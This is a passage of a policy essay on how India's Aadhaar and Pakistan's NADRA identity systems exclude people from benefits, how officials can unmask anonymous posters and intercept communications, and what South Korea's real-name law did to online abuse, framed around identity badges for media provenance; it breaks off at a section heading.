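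Drèze and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from a June 2017 survey of 890 randomly chosen households in 32 Jharkhand villages, describing compulsory authentication as "pain without gain". Widows, elderly people and manual workers suffered most. The Wire reported the survey's initial finding that 10–15% of the population was missing out. *Aadhaar-based Biometric Authentication for PDS and Food Security* (Menon, 2017) found that only 52% of card-holding households in Jharkhand's Ranchi district bought their rations in August 2016. Menon considers the compulsory check a key cause, but without a comparison group it's hard to say how much of the shortfall the check caused.

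Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar. The experiment's survey data suggest that 6% of cards in the ten study districts disappeared between October 2016 and May 2018, and that most had belonged to real households. Families with unlinked cards tended to be poorer, less educated and lower-caste, and officials did not warn them that their cards would stop working. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family had lost its card this way, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar*, attributes more than twenty deaths in the state to the denial of rations after Aadhaar became compulsory.

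Biometric checks don't always exclude people. An earlier programme in Andhra Pradesh paid pensions and wages from a rural jobs scheme through biometric smartcards. Leakage fell by 41% in the jobs scheme and 47% in the pension scheme. Access to pensions did not change, and more households gained access to the jobs scheme, according to J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*. After more than a decade of such studies, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend first that governments protect people against exclusion, including with fallbacks that work offline. They also advise using Aadhaar to improve people's experience of a service before looking for savings.

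### UIDAI's savings figures and fallbacks

UIDAI and the IT ministry reply that the law already protects people who cannot use Aadhaar. Under the Aadhaar Act, no eligible person may lose a benefit because they have no number or cannot authenticate, and agencies must offer another way to prove identity. The ministry's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) repeats this duty and states that UIDAI keeps no information on the purpose of an authentication. This is good for privacy, but UIDAI therefore cannot tell from its own records how many failed checks left someone without a meal.

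The government can also point to public approval. In the 2019 survey, 92% of people were satisfied with Aadhaar, and 80% of recipients thought it had made rations, pensions or public work more reliable. Only 0.8% had lost a major benefit for Aadhaar-related reasons, compared with 3.3% for other reasons. Even among people excluded from a service because of Aadhaar problems, 67% were satisfied with Aadhaar. Despite this approval, 0.8% of a very large population is still millions of people who lost a major benefit because of Aadhaar.

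UIDAI's presentation in ID4Africa credits direct benefit transfers, payments that go straight to recipients' bank accounts, with saving about US$90 billion by March 2024. The government apparently pays out much less than it thinks it would have without the reforms, but the total does not show how much of the difference came from removing fraud. A state spends less when it cancels a duplicate card, but also when it cancels a genuine family's card by mistake. Jharkhand's government listed the cancellation of "fake" ration cards among its main achievements, but most of those cards belonged to real people.

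The same doubt applies to the 68 million ration cards that states removed between 2013 and 2025. Many were probably removed correctly, since people die, move and register twice. The parliamentary committee that reported the figure in July 2026 thought the removals had improved the targeting of subsidies. It also noted that states could add 7.9 million people before reaching the legal limit, and recommended that they look for eligible households that had been left out. A useful savings estimate would require checking a sample of the cancelled cards to see how many belonged to people who were alive and entitled to food.

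Face authentication is UIDAI's main answer to worn fingerprints. In its 2025 reply the ministry called it especially useful for elderly people and manual labourers. On 1 October 2026 UIDAI launched it for ration distribution, according to the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026). This could help people like Sukra Oram, who enrolled in Aadhaar but could no longer pass the biometric check after her hands changed with age. She died at 82 without recovering her benefits, according to The Wire's *Digital Exclusion*.

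The alternatives to fingerprint checks also fail some people. A food department in one Punjab district introduced iris scans at all 471 of its ration depots for people whose fingerprints fail, but anyone who has had a lens implanted in their eye since enrolling must update their Aadhaar record first, the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported. Elderly people are the most likely to have both worn fingerprints and eye surgery. Face checks need a smartphone and a connection, which many ration shops lack.

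Face checks would suit social media better, because anyone posting a video already has a phone and a connection. But if a platform accepted weaker matches so that more elderly people could pass, it would also let through more impostors, like the alleged gang in Ahmedabad.

India has tightened Aadhaar requirements for some benefits and loosened them for others. Since 1 October 2026 households have needed a biometric check to buy subsidised cooking gas. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) says this rule raises questions about how voluntary Aadhaar still is. Two weeks after it took effect, the social justice ministry announced that people could receive benefits from its schemes without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026).

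### Blocked cards in Pakistan

Pakistan can also take away a working ID. NADRA blocks identity cards when officials suspect the holder is not a citizen, or when they have doubts about someone else in the holder's family tree. Nationality For All reports that the government blocks cards without due process and that re-verification has sometimes taken as long as five years. In the meantime, the person may be unable to vote, use a bank, get a passport or buy a SIM card. NADRA has reason to look for false entries, since some of its own staff have helped issue fake cards.

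Pashtuns, an ethnic group whose homeland spans the border between Pakistan and Afghanistan, have long complained that NADRA blocks their cards more often than other people's. A blocked ID can also affect someone's access to the media. In October 2019 NADRA declared Hafiz Hamdullah, a former senator and critic of the government, a foreigner and cancelled his card. The broadcasting regulator then told television channels not to put him on air. The Islamabad High Court suspended NADRA's decision within days, and in 2021 ruled that NADRA had no power to decide who is a citizen.

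A former senator could get a court to act quickly, but most people cannot. Nationality For All described ID blocking without due process four years after the ruling, so the practice evidently continued. The Digital Nation Pakistan Act of 2025 also bars courts from questioning decisions officials make under it. NADRA issues digital IDs under an older law, so it is unclear whether the bar would apply to digital IDs that NADRA blocks.

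Many Bengali-speaking residents of Pakistan have never had a national identity card (CNIC). A CNIC requires proof of citizenship, and families who migrated decades ago often lack the documents. The government has offered some of them an Alien Registration Card, which allows them to stay, open a bank account and work in the private sector. In Machar Colony, a settlement in Karachi, women and children without citizenship peel shrimp by hand for more than ten hours a day. If one of them filmed the conditions in a shrimp shed, she would have no CNIC to verify an account with.

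Each card must be linked to a father or husband in the family tree, which also makes it harder for divorced women, transgender people, abandoned children and the children of single mothers to get one. To get her ID, a woman trying to publish evidence of domestic violence might need documents from the man she is accusing.

NADRA's recent remedies mostly help people who already have a valid card. Since 20 January 2026, anyone whose fingerprints fail can pass a facial recognition check at a NADRA centre and get, for a small fee, a certificate that other organisations can accept. The certificate is valid for seven days, according to Abbasi's *Pakistan rolls out facial recognition to fix biometric verification failures*. That is long enough to open a bank account, but someone who needed continuous verification would have to get 52 certificates a year. NADRA plans to offer the check through its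 phone app, which would be much more convenient.

Other programmes reach some people who have never enrolled. NADRA sends hundreds of registration vans to rural areas, and UNDP has worked with it to register more women as voters and to provide identity cards in flood-hit areas. None of these measures helps someone whose card NADRA has blocked.

### A true video without a badge

The ration studies measure who fails an ID check, not whom viewers believe, so applying them to media is an inference. Suppose Sumitra, a 68-year-old widow in a Jharkhand village, films a ration dealer handing over 20 kilograms of rice and recording 25. She posts the video under her own name but has no verified badge, because her fingerprints fail to authenticate and her Aadhaar record lists her late husband's phone number. The dealer's account is verified through the state ID system, and he uses it to say that her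 video is AI-generated.

Viewers could distrust Sumitra's video without being careless. Let f be the share of videos that are fake, h the share of genuine videos that carry a badge and q the share of fakes that do. The chance that a video without a badge is fake is then

P = f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + (1 − f)(1 − h)].

Suppose 10% of videos are fake and no forger has a badge. If only 5% of genuine videos carry one, a video without a badge has a 10.5% chance of being fake, barely above the 10% base rate. If 95% of genuine videos carry one, the chance rises to 69%. Sumitra's video is genuine in both cases, but wider coverage makes it look much more suspicious. Even if half of the forgers got badges, for example by renting accounts, the chance at 95% coverage would still be 53%.

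These percentages are invented, and real viewers don't calculate like this, but experiments suggest that labels change how people judge unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand showed Americans true and false headlines. When they put warnings on only some of the false ones, people found the unmarked headlines more believable. When they also marked some true headlines as verified, this effect disappeared and in some cases slightly reversed. A system that marks only verified sources might therefore make everything else seem a little less believable.

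Feng, Ritchie and colleagues tested provenance records directly in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), an online experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain. The records helped people doubt deceptive media, but incomplete or invalid records sometimes led them to disbelieve honest media. Neither experiment tested a badge based on a national ID, and audiences in Jharkhand or Karachi may react differently. Neighbours who buy rice from the same dealer as Sumitra would probably believe her without a badge, but a television newsroom in Delhi might not.

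A newsroom could send a reporter to the village or compare Sumitra's video with footage from other customers. This would help her as a sympathetic shopkeeper helps a customer whose fingerprint fails. But it takes time and money, so a newsroom is more likely to do it for a national scandal than for five missing kilograms of rice.

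## Who can look up the name, and how that power has been used

Sumitra posted her ration video under her own name. If a neighbour had filmed the same scene and posted it anonymously, the dealer would have wanted to know who it was. The platform or the neighbour's phone company might have been able to tell him. Indian law lets police, courts, intelligence agencies and, since February 2026, private complainants seek a name, under conditions that vary widely.

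| Route in India | Who decides | What the applicant must show | Does the person find out? | Way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a platform under the IT Rules | An authorised government agency | A written purpose, such as verifying an identity or investigating an offence | Only if the platform tells them | Petition to a High Court |
| Disclosure to a complainant under the 2026 rule | The platform | That the user broke the ban on certain synthetic media, and that the complainant is a victim or acts for one | The rule does not require it | Complaint afterwards |
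| Interception order under the IT Act | The home secretary of the Union or a state | A listed ground, such as state security or the investigation of an offence | No | Review by a committee of officials |
| Court order under the Aadhaar Act | A High Court judge | The Act sets no fixed test | Yes, the judge must offer them a hearing | Appeal to a higher court |
| National security direction under the Aadhaar Act | A Secretary to the central government | That disclosure is in the interest of national security | No | Review by a committee of officials |

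### Orders to a platform

Police usually begin with the platform, as they did when they asked Meta about the Mandanna video. The rule that gives a platform 72 hours to reply covers any information "under its control or possession", according to the text on Indian Kanoon. The agency must state a purpose in a written order, but it doesn't need a judge's approval or evidence that the user probably committed a crime. The criminal procedure code also lets the officer in charge of a police station demand records they consider necessary or desirable for an investigation.

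Neither power requires anyone to tell the user, so notice depends on company policy. Under its *Guidelines for law enforcement*, X's policy is to notify users unless the law forbids it, with possible exceptions for threats to life, child sexual exploitation and terrorism. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, the IT Rules require a large platform that blocks a user's content on its own initiative to notify the user and offer a way to dispute the decision. The platform has no such duty when it gives the user's name to the police.

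A ruling from October 2026 may help to change this. Haryana Police had sent Meta a notice about the Facebook page of a news outlet, Haryana 24 News Network. The Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside because the officer lacked the authority to issue it, and ordered Meta to restore the page within 24 hours (Mehta 2026, *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders*). The court also held that users must receive a copy of such notices. It based this duty on natural justice, the principle that people should be able to answer a case against them, and read the duty into the IT Rules (Bar & Bench, *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*). The ruling concerns takedowns, but a lawyer could make the same argument about identity requests. Police would answer that a warning gives a suspect time to destroy evidence, but that objection is much weaker when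 users are notified after disclosure.

The government also wants platforms to be able to keep user records longer. The draft amendments in MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) would add that the 180-day retention period for closed accounts applies "without prejudice" to any longer retention duty in another law. The Global Network Initiative, a group that works with technology companies on human rights, warns in its *GNI Statement on Indias Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* that such measures could undermine trust in digital services if the measures lack adequate safeguards and transparency.

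### Disclosure to the person who complains

The February 2026 rules on synthetic media added a new recipient for the name, a complainant who is a victim of banned synthetic content or who acts for one. The ban covers the synthetic media that tools must block, including intimate images shared without consent and deceptive depictions of real people. Platforms that learn of a violation must take "expeditious and appropriate action", which may include "disclosure of the identity of the violating user" to the complainant.

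Commentators disagree about how much the clause changes. In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, a post on an Indian law blog, Nanda (2026) reads it as requiring platforms to disclose names without oversight by a judge or official, and fears that complainants could use it to harass or dox people. The government portal Vikaspedia describes a narrower power, under which platforms disclose a name only "where required under applicable law" and with due process. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* also mentions those safeguards, but predicts that anonymity will protect users less than before.

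The dispute is about what "in accordance with applicable law" means. If another law must already require the disclosure, the clause adds little, since a person who sues over a fake can ask a court to order the platform to identify the user. If the platform must only avoid breaking another law, it can decide by itself. Under the rule, a violation "may" lead to disclosure, so a platform probably has some freedom to refuse. But a company worried about losing its safe harbour might disclose the name anyway.

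WITNESS objects that the clause does not require platforms to notify the user, let the user contest the identification, or apply a clear standard to the complainant's claim. MeitY added the clause after the public consultation on the October 2025 draft, so nobody could comment on it. WITNESS wants a court to authorise each disclosure and the user to be notified first. It warns that even court orders carry risks in places where law enforcement has been used against journalists and activists.

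Suppose the ration dealer complains that the neighbour's video is a deepfake of him. The platform must decide whether the video is synthetic, perhaps with detection tools that WITNESS has found inconsistent. If the platform wrongly agrees with the dealer, it may give him the name of the person who filmed him. A user can complain afterwards to the platform's grievance officer, and then to an appeal committee appointed by the government, but neither can undo the disclosure.

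The clause could help a student whose former boyfriend has posted a sexual deepfake of her. She may need his name to seek a court order against him, and the police may take months to act. But the clause would also help a stalker who claimed to be acting for a victim. A rule that sent the name to a judge or a specialist police unit, with a short deadline, would help the student nearly as well.

Many platforms could currently disclose only an email address or phone number. A mistaken disclosure would be much more dangerous if platforms had verified legal names from the KYC checks that the women's committee recommended.

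### Interception orders

An interception order lets an agency watch an account or a phone line as people use it. Under section 69 of the Information Technology Act, the Union home secretary or a state home secretary can order an agency to intercept, monitor or decrypt information on a computer. The grounds include national security, public order and the investigation of any offence. An order lasts up to 60 days, and the government can renew it for up to 180 days in total.

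A committee of senior officials meets at least every two months to review the orders and can cancel those it finds unlawful. No judge takes part in the process. The rules require secrecy, so the person targeted usually learns of an order only if prosecutors use the material at trial. Someone who is never tried will probably never know, which makes the right to petition a High Court nearly useless.

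An official acting under section 69 can also order a platform to trace the first originator of a message, but only under the stricter conditions of Rule 4(2).

### Asking UIDAI

The central Aadhaar database has stronger protection than any platform's records. Indian Kanoon's *Section 33 in The Aadhaar Act, 2016* (2016) sets out two ways to obtain information from it. The first, under section 33(1), allows a High Court judge to order UIDAI to disclose identity information or authentication records, but never fingerprints or iris scans. The judge must first give UIDAI and the Aadhaar holder an opportunity to be heard.

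After UIDAI received a written request for information in February 2022, its lawyer told the High Court hearing the matter that only that court could order the disclosure, according to the record on Indian Kanoon.

The hearing protects only people whom investigators have already identified, because nobody can invite the person who posted a fake to court if police don't know who it was. A judge could order UIDAI to disclose the phone number or address linked to a known Aadhaar number, but that order would come at the end of an investigation.

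Section 33(2) lets a Secretary, the most senior rank in an Indian ministry, direct disclosure in the interest of national security. A committee of the Cabinet Secretary and two other Secretaries must review each direction before it takes effect. A direction lasts three months, and the government can extend it by three more months after another review. The ID holder receives no hearing.

A national security direction lifts section 29's ban on using fingerprints and iris scans for other purposes, but not its ban on sharing them. Read literally, this would let UIDAI search its fingerprint records for a suspect and hand over only the name. No court appears to have tested this reading.

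Investigators often don't need to go to UIDAI, though. A phone company or bank that has checked a customer with Aadhaar has its own copy of the most useful details, the name and address, and police can ask for it without a High Court order. The court order is the Act's strictest safeguard, but it protects only UIDAI's original record.

### What the Supreme Court allowed and struck down

Several of these safeguards exist because of *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), in which the Supreme Court of India upheld the Aadhaar Act by a majority but removed or narrowed parts of it.

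The majority applied a four-part proportionality test to the Act. The government must have a legitimate goal and a suitable means of reaching it. There must be no less restrictive measure that would work equally well, and the effect on the person must not be disproportionate. The Act passed because the government wanted to deliver welfare to poor people and collected little information to do so. The state could therefore require Aadhaar for subsidies and welfare schemes. The judges also upheld a law linking Aadhaar to tax numbers.

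In 2018, a majority of India's Supreme Court rejected the claim that Aadhaar creates a surveillance state. It reasoned that UIDAI does not learn the location or purpose of an authentication, that the law forbids anyone to merge the separate stores of information, and that the requesting organisation receives a yes or a no. This reasoning would not easily apply to an identity link for media, which works by joining separate stores of information. UIDAI also knows which organisation requested each check, and a request from a ration shop or a dating app makes its purpose fairly clear, even if nobody records it.

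Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, the only dissenter, would have struck down the whole Act. He warned that an Aadhaar number stored in many databases can be used to link them.

The majority was less careful about exclusion. It relied on UIDAI's claim of 99.76% biometric accuracy and called the claim that some people were excluded an "unproven plea". The official match rate in early 2018 was only 93.5%, although the two numbers may measure different things.

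The Court made four changes that bear on looking up a name:

- **Logs.** UIDAI's regulations let it keep authentication records for six months and archive them for five more years. The Court struck down the archive and held that six months was enough, unless a court or a pending dispute required the records.
- **Court orders.** The Court added the holder's right to a hearing before disclosure and a right to challenge the order in a higher court.
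- **National security.** It accepted disclosure on this ground but ruled that a Joint Secretary was too junior to order it. It wanted a more senior officer, preferably with a judicial officer.
- **Private companies.** Section 57 had let any company or person use Aadhaar to establish identity, even on the basis of a contract alone. The Court struck this part down and held that every such use needs a law behind it.

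The limit on logs protects privacy but can also destroy evidence that an innocent person needs. The businessman in Ahmedabad whose Aadhaar record a gang allegedly took over might want to prove which device and company handled the fraudulent checks. If he discovered the theft eight months later, UIDAI would have deleted that information. The eSign provider would still have the form with his name and photograph, because it must keep its evidence for at least seven years.

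### How private use came back

India's Parliament amended the Aadhaar Act in July 2019. Only a High Court judge, rather than a District Judge, can now order disclosure, a stricter rule than the Supreme Court had asked for. Parliament also required national security directions to come from a Secretary, a more senior official than before. It did not add the judicial officer the Court had preferred, so only officials decide and review those directions.

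The same amendment removed section 57 and reopened private use in a more limited form. Banks and phone companies can use Aadhaar to verify customers who volunteer it, and they must accept other documents. Parliament also recognised "offline verification", in which a person shows a signed Aadhaar document and the recipient doesn't contact UIDAI. The credentials that UIDAI now suggests for social media badges build on this method.

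In January 2025 the government again loosened the rules on Aadhaar authentication. Until then, only government bodies could apply to use it for purposes such as preventing waste in public spending. Private organisations can now apply too, and the permitted purposes include making services easier to access. An applicant has to justify its proposal to a ministry, and UIDAI examines the proposal before the government approves it.

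The 2018 judgment does not rule out Aadhaar checks on social media, since a platform could try to join the banks, insurers and phone companies that already use Aadhaar authentication. Under it, though, a platform can't introduce the checks just by adding a clause to its terms of service. If a law made them compulsory, a court would have to apply the four-part proportionality test. The government would probably find it hardest to show that nothing less restrictive works as well, since signed official statements or checks on advertisers would prevent some of the same harm.

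### Pakistan's legal powers

Pakistan's main law on online investigations is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 (PECA). Investigators generally need a court warrant to obtain stored traffic data or the content of messages. If an officer thinks data might disappear, they can demand it by written notice and inform the court within 24 hours. A court can also order real-time collection. The Act doesn't require anyone to notify the account holder.

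The 2025 amendment set up the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency and indirectly widened these powers. Investigators can use PECA's powers for any offence in the Act, so the new false-information offence, which carries up to three years in prison, gives them more reasons to ask who posted something. The offence could cover a doctored video of a general or a genuine one that an official calls false.

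*Authorities' surveillance capabilities, including online*, a country assessment by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), finds that the authorities have repeatedly used PECA against activists, journalists and the political opposition. It attributes this partly to the law's vague wording on hate speech, defamation and "cyber terrorism".

Other laws govern interception. The Investigation for Fair Trial Act of 2013 requires a warrant from a High Court judge. In July 2024, the federal government used an older telecom law to authorise officers of sufficient rank in Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the military's main spy agency, to intercept calls and messages without a judge's approval.

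### The audio leaks case

A lawsuit produced the best evidence of how interception works in Pakistan. Bushra Bibi, the wife of former prime minister Imran Khan, went to the Islamabad High Court after recordings of her private calls were leaked. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies told the court that they did not tap phones and lacked the capacity to do so. But under questioning, the telecom regulator (PTA) acknowledged that it had ordered phone companies to install a Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS) for "designated agencies", according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* (2025).

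The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The regulator had less reason to invent a system than the agencies had to deny one, and it was describing its own orders. Pakistan's Supreme Court suspended the High Court's proceedings in August 2024, and there appears to have been no final ruling since on whether the system is lawful.

Amnesty International investigated the system for a year with journalists and technical groups, and published its findings in September 2025. The investigation drew on the court case, trade databases, licensing agreements and leaked files from a Chinese supplier. When a state agent enters a phone number, LIMS shows the phone's location, calls and text messages. It also shows which websites the person visits, and the pages themselves if the site doesn't encrypt its traffic. A separate firewall, WMS 2.0, can block websites and virtual private networks.

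LIMS would therefore be much better at following a known person than at finding who made a fake. Most large platforms encrypt their traffic, so an operator might see that a phone connected to Facebook at 9:14 p.m. but not what the person posted. To trace a video, investigators would still need to get a phone number from the platform or from a user in the chat. With the number, they could find the phone and everyone the person had called or texted.

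News reports have sometimes overstated the scale. The Diplomat's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Pakistan* (2025) reported that the authorities are monitoring more than four million citizens, and Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) reported this as an allegation. The regulator's testimony was about capacity. Phone companies must be able to put up to 2% of their customers under surveillance at once, which is slightly over four million people. Nobody outside the government knows how many people it watches. The number could be far lower on a given day, but because operators can switch targets, it could be far more than four million over a year.

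Amnesty also reports that the authorities often ignore the warrant requirement. A journalist told its researchers that after he published a story on corruption, officials questioned people he had contacted, even on WhatsApp, about why he had called them. This is one man's account, and he could not be sure how the officials had learned of his calls.

The Pakistani government did not answer Amnesty's letters. The technology, interior and information ministries and the PTA did not respond to questions from Reuters either, so the denials in court are the closest thing to an official reply. Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates that supplies the monitoring centres, told Amnesty that it sells them only to law enforcement and does not make LIMS. Ben Wagner, a professor of human rights and technology, said that monitoring centres for mobile calls are common worldwide, but he considers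 combining them with a public internet filter much rarer and more worrying.

### Whether NADRA feeds the system

The interception system, LIMS, is linked to NADRA's records at least indirectly, because operators hold a CNIC number for every SIM. Amnesty found that LIMS lets the authorities sift through operators' subscriber data, and Dawn reported that they need only a phone number to begin. An officer who enters a phone number can therefore probably see the CNIC behind it and then ask NADRA about the holder.

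No public evidence appears to show a direct connection between LIMS and NADRA's database. Amnesty's announcement of its findings doesn't mention NADRA. It isn't known whether an officer can open a NADRA record from the same screen or has to send a separate request, whether NADRA logs such requests, or whether it ever supplies face images or fingerprints for this purpose.

Whether an officer must request records from NADRA or can reach them through an automatic connection would matter a lot to someone under investigation. A separate request takes time and leaves a record that a court could later examine. An automatic connection would let one officer go from a phone number to a person's relatives in seconds, perhaps without anyone at NADRA knowing. The central authority under the Digital Nation Pakistan Act could make such connections easier to build, but that doesn't prove that one exists.

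### New uses for old records

Critics of national ID systems often warn that governments will find new uses for the data. Plenty of evidence shows that they do, and there is also evidence that courts sometimes stop them.

| Record | New use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | Linking numbers to voter lists, 2015 | The Election Commission stopped after a Supreme Court order; Parliament authorised voluntary linking in 2021 |
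| Aadhaar | Compulsory re-verification of every SIM card, 2017 | The Supreme Court quashed the order in 2018 |
| Aadhaar | Identity checks by private companies under contract | The Supreme Court struck this down in 2018; later amendments allowed some of it |
| Aadhaar | A condition for school admission | The Supreme Court ruled it out in 2018 |
| Aadhaar fingerprints | Police searches for unknown people | Two High Courts refused in 2025; the Kerala High Court directed a comparison in October 2026 |
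| Pakistan's list of SIMs and CNICs | Cutting off people who had not filed tax returns, 2024 | The tax authority ordered it; one operator won temporary court protection |
| NADRA photographs | Naming suspects in footage of the May 2023 riots | In use |
| NADRA citizenship records | Declaring a critic of the government a foreigner, 2019 | The Islamabad High Court suspended the decision and later ruled that NADRA lacked the power |

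The use of Aadhaar to check voter lists stopped and later returned. In 2015 the Election Commission began collecting voters' Aadhaar numbers to find duplicate entries, and it linked more than 300 million before the Supreme Court restricted Aadhaar to a few welfare purposes. The 2021 law gave the practice a legal basis but barred officials from removing voters merely because they had not supplied a number. New uses can also help the holder. In September 2025 the Supreme Court told the commission to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity from voters in Bihar, because many lacked other documents.

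The Pakistani tax case is more relevant to media provenance, because it involved the same list that would link an account to a person. The government ordered the 2015 SIM checks to trace terrorists' phones. Nine years later, the tax authority ordered operators to block about 500,000 SIMs belonging to people who had not filed returns. The list already connected numbers to CNICs, so the authority only had to compare it with its own records.

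The table can't show how often officials put ID data to new uses, because it includes only cases that attracted lawsuits or press coverage. It does suggest that courts are likely to stop new uses mainly when officials act without a law. The Indian telecom department made SIM verification compulsory by circular, and the Supreme Court quashed the circular because it was only an executive instruction. NADRA similarly had no legal power to decide who was a citizen.

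India's 2024 advisory on deepfakes was also an executive instruction. If MeitY had tried to enforce its call for identifiers that could lead to a user, a company could have used the SIM judgment to challenge it. The ministry's 2026 draft would weaken that defence by adding a rule on "Compliance with Clarifications, Advisories and Directions", although a court could still ask whether a particular advisory was proportionate.

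Some limits have lasted for years. For example, UIDAI has refused to search its biometrics for the police, although the Kerala direction is now a serious challenge to that refusal.

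## What identity requirements do to speech

Officials in India and Pakistan can often find out who is behind an account, and people who know this may keep lawful posts to themselves, which critics call a chilling effect. Supporters hope the same knowledge will deter people from harassing others or spreading fakes. South Korea also tried linking accounts to identities, requiring its largest websites to verify their users between 2007 and 2012.

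### South Korea's real-name law

In 2005 someone on a South Korean subway photographed a young woman who had refused to clean up after her dog, and posted the pictures online. Within days strangers had published her identity and details of her past. Cho and Kim use the case to illustrate online harassment in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. Election forums already had to check identities when the National Assembly passed a broader law in January 2007, which took effect that July. The Constitutional Court of Korea, which reviewed the law in 2012, traced it to a series of incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed and attacked people.

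The South Korean law required a website to verify a person's identity before letting them post. Most sites used credit rating agencies, which checked the person's name against details such as their resident registration number, the national ID number. The site had to keep the identity details for as long as the post stayed online and for six months afterwards. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won.

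At first the law covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, exempted blogs and social networks because it regarded them as private.

The law made users traceable without naming them in public, since they could still post under nicknames. China's verified accounts do the same, and India's KYC proposal would too. The law is therefore a better guide to the effects of tracing people through accounts than to the effects of signed media, where every viewer can read the name.

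Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites were already checking resident numbers at sign-up before the law, and that existing members did not have to do anything new. All studies of the law therefore mainly measure how people reacted to learning that it now backed those checks. A country that imposed checks on anonymous accounts might see a larger effect on both abuse and lawful speech.

### Abusive posts before and after

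The ministry and the web portal Daum disagreed about the measure from the first month. A ministry official said nasty posts had "plummeted" during the trial run, while Daum said the measure had hardly worked, The Korea Times (2007) reported. Daum's spokeswoman pointed to the abuse that filled its pages after the Taliban kidnapped a group of Koreans in Afghanistan.

Researchers later made more careful comparisons. *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) studied a community portal just before and after the law took effect. Cho and Kim collected about two million posts from a political forum where people used nicknames. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared news sites in April 2012, when some had stopped checking identities because the government had announced the end of the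 law. The regulator also did its own study, and Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, relayed the main result from a news report.

| Study | Comparison | Abusive content | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo, Nah and Choi | One portal, ten days before and after the law | Fell in replies but not in original posts | Fewer posts and replies, more deletions |
| Cho and Kim | One nickname forum, 60 days before and after | Posts with swear words fell from 5.16% to 3.71% | Posts fell briefly, then recovered |
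| Regulator | Comments before and after the law | Malicious comments fell by 0.9% | Not reported |
| Cho and Kwon | 13,219 comments on 26 news sites, with and without checks | 18.1% of comments on sites with checks, 11.5% on sites without | Not measured |

Cho and Kim's result is the most favourable to the law. In the same weeks of 2006, the share of posts with swear words rose from 5.95% to 6.68%. If 2007 would otherwise have followed the same pattern, the law cut swearing by about 2.2 percentage points, or more than a third. Swearing hardly changed on a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, as one would expect if the law worked by making people feel identifiable. But swearing on that forum fell by 1.7 points in the same weeks of 2006, so other factors clearly affected it too.

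It is also unclear whether individuals became politer. The share of posts with swear words halved after the law among the forum's most active users. But Cho and Kim also followed people who had sworn in the month before. The heavy users in this group were more likely to swear again than similar people had been a year earlier, while the light users were less likely. Some of the overall improvement may have come from abusive people leaving or new people joining.

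Woo, Nah and Choi found that abusive replies to abusive posts fell sharply but abusive replies to civil posts did not, which may explain some of the mixed results. The law seems to have restrained people who lost their temper in an argument more than those who set out to insult somebody. An identity link would likewise probably deter people who make deepfakes on impulse more than those who plan them.

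Cho and Kwon's figures are weak evidence that the law did harm. Only five of the 26 sites still checked identities, and 7.7% of commenters on those sites were heavy users, compared with 1.9% on the others. A few people can change such figures a lot. One heavy user, for example, swore in 32 of 48 comments. The gap in swearing between the two groups of sites shrank only a little, to about six percentage points, after the researchers matched commenters by how much they wrote, but matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the sites' readers.

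Together, the studies suggest that traceability reduced abuse a little or not at all. They all measured rude words, mostly from fixed lists. A fake video of a minister announcing a bank closure contains no swear words, so these results don't show whether a real-name law would reduce deceptive media.

### Displaying information about the poster

A name that other users can see may affect what people write differently from a name in a company's files. Cho and Kwon could test this because all 26 sites they studied let people comment through a social media account, which displayed their profile beside the comment. Of those comments, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% from people who used an ordinary account. Cho and Kwon argue that people worry about their image among friends and readers, while a legal threat feels remote.

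The commenters chose which account to use, though, and someone planning to insult a candidate had good reason not to attach a profile photo. After the researchers matched similar commenters, the gap narrowed to about five points. The difference was not significant among people who wrote only one to three comments. The result gives some support to voluntary badges and signatures, but compulsory ones might not have the same effect on people who would have refused them.

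A visible record can also discourage ordinary users. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, studied a website that began showing everyone each user's comment history. Malicious comments fell, but so did every other kind, and the researchers treat the overall fall as a side effect. Signed media is fairly similar, because a person who signs every video with one identity creates the same kind of public history.

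Since 2022 Chinese platforms have also displayed each user's province or country beside their posts. The effect of such rules is hard to measure in China because censors also delete posts. If criticism of a local official became rarer after a new rule, users might have become more cautious or censors more active. Censors might also leave more criticism up once it was rare enough to tolerate. *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, an article comparing South Korea, China and Facebook, observes that ruling parties tend to favour real-name policies to silence criticism, but that motive does not show how well the policies work.

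Anonymity may also contribute less to online abuse than it seems. Asia Economy's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?* describes a study of about 8,000 internet users that found only a weak link between anonymity and aggression. A small number of hostile people post so visibly that online discussion seems more hostile than its participants are overall. If so, platforms might reduce abuse more by dealing with those few accounts than by identifying everyone.

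### Who stopped posting

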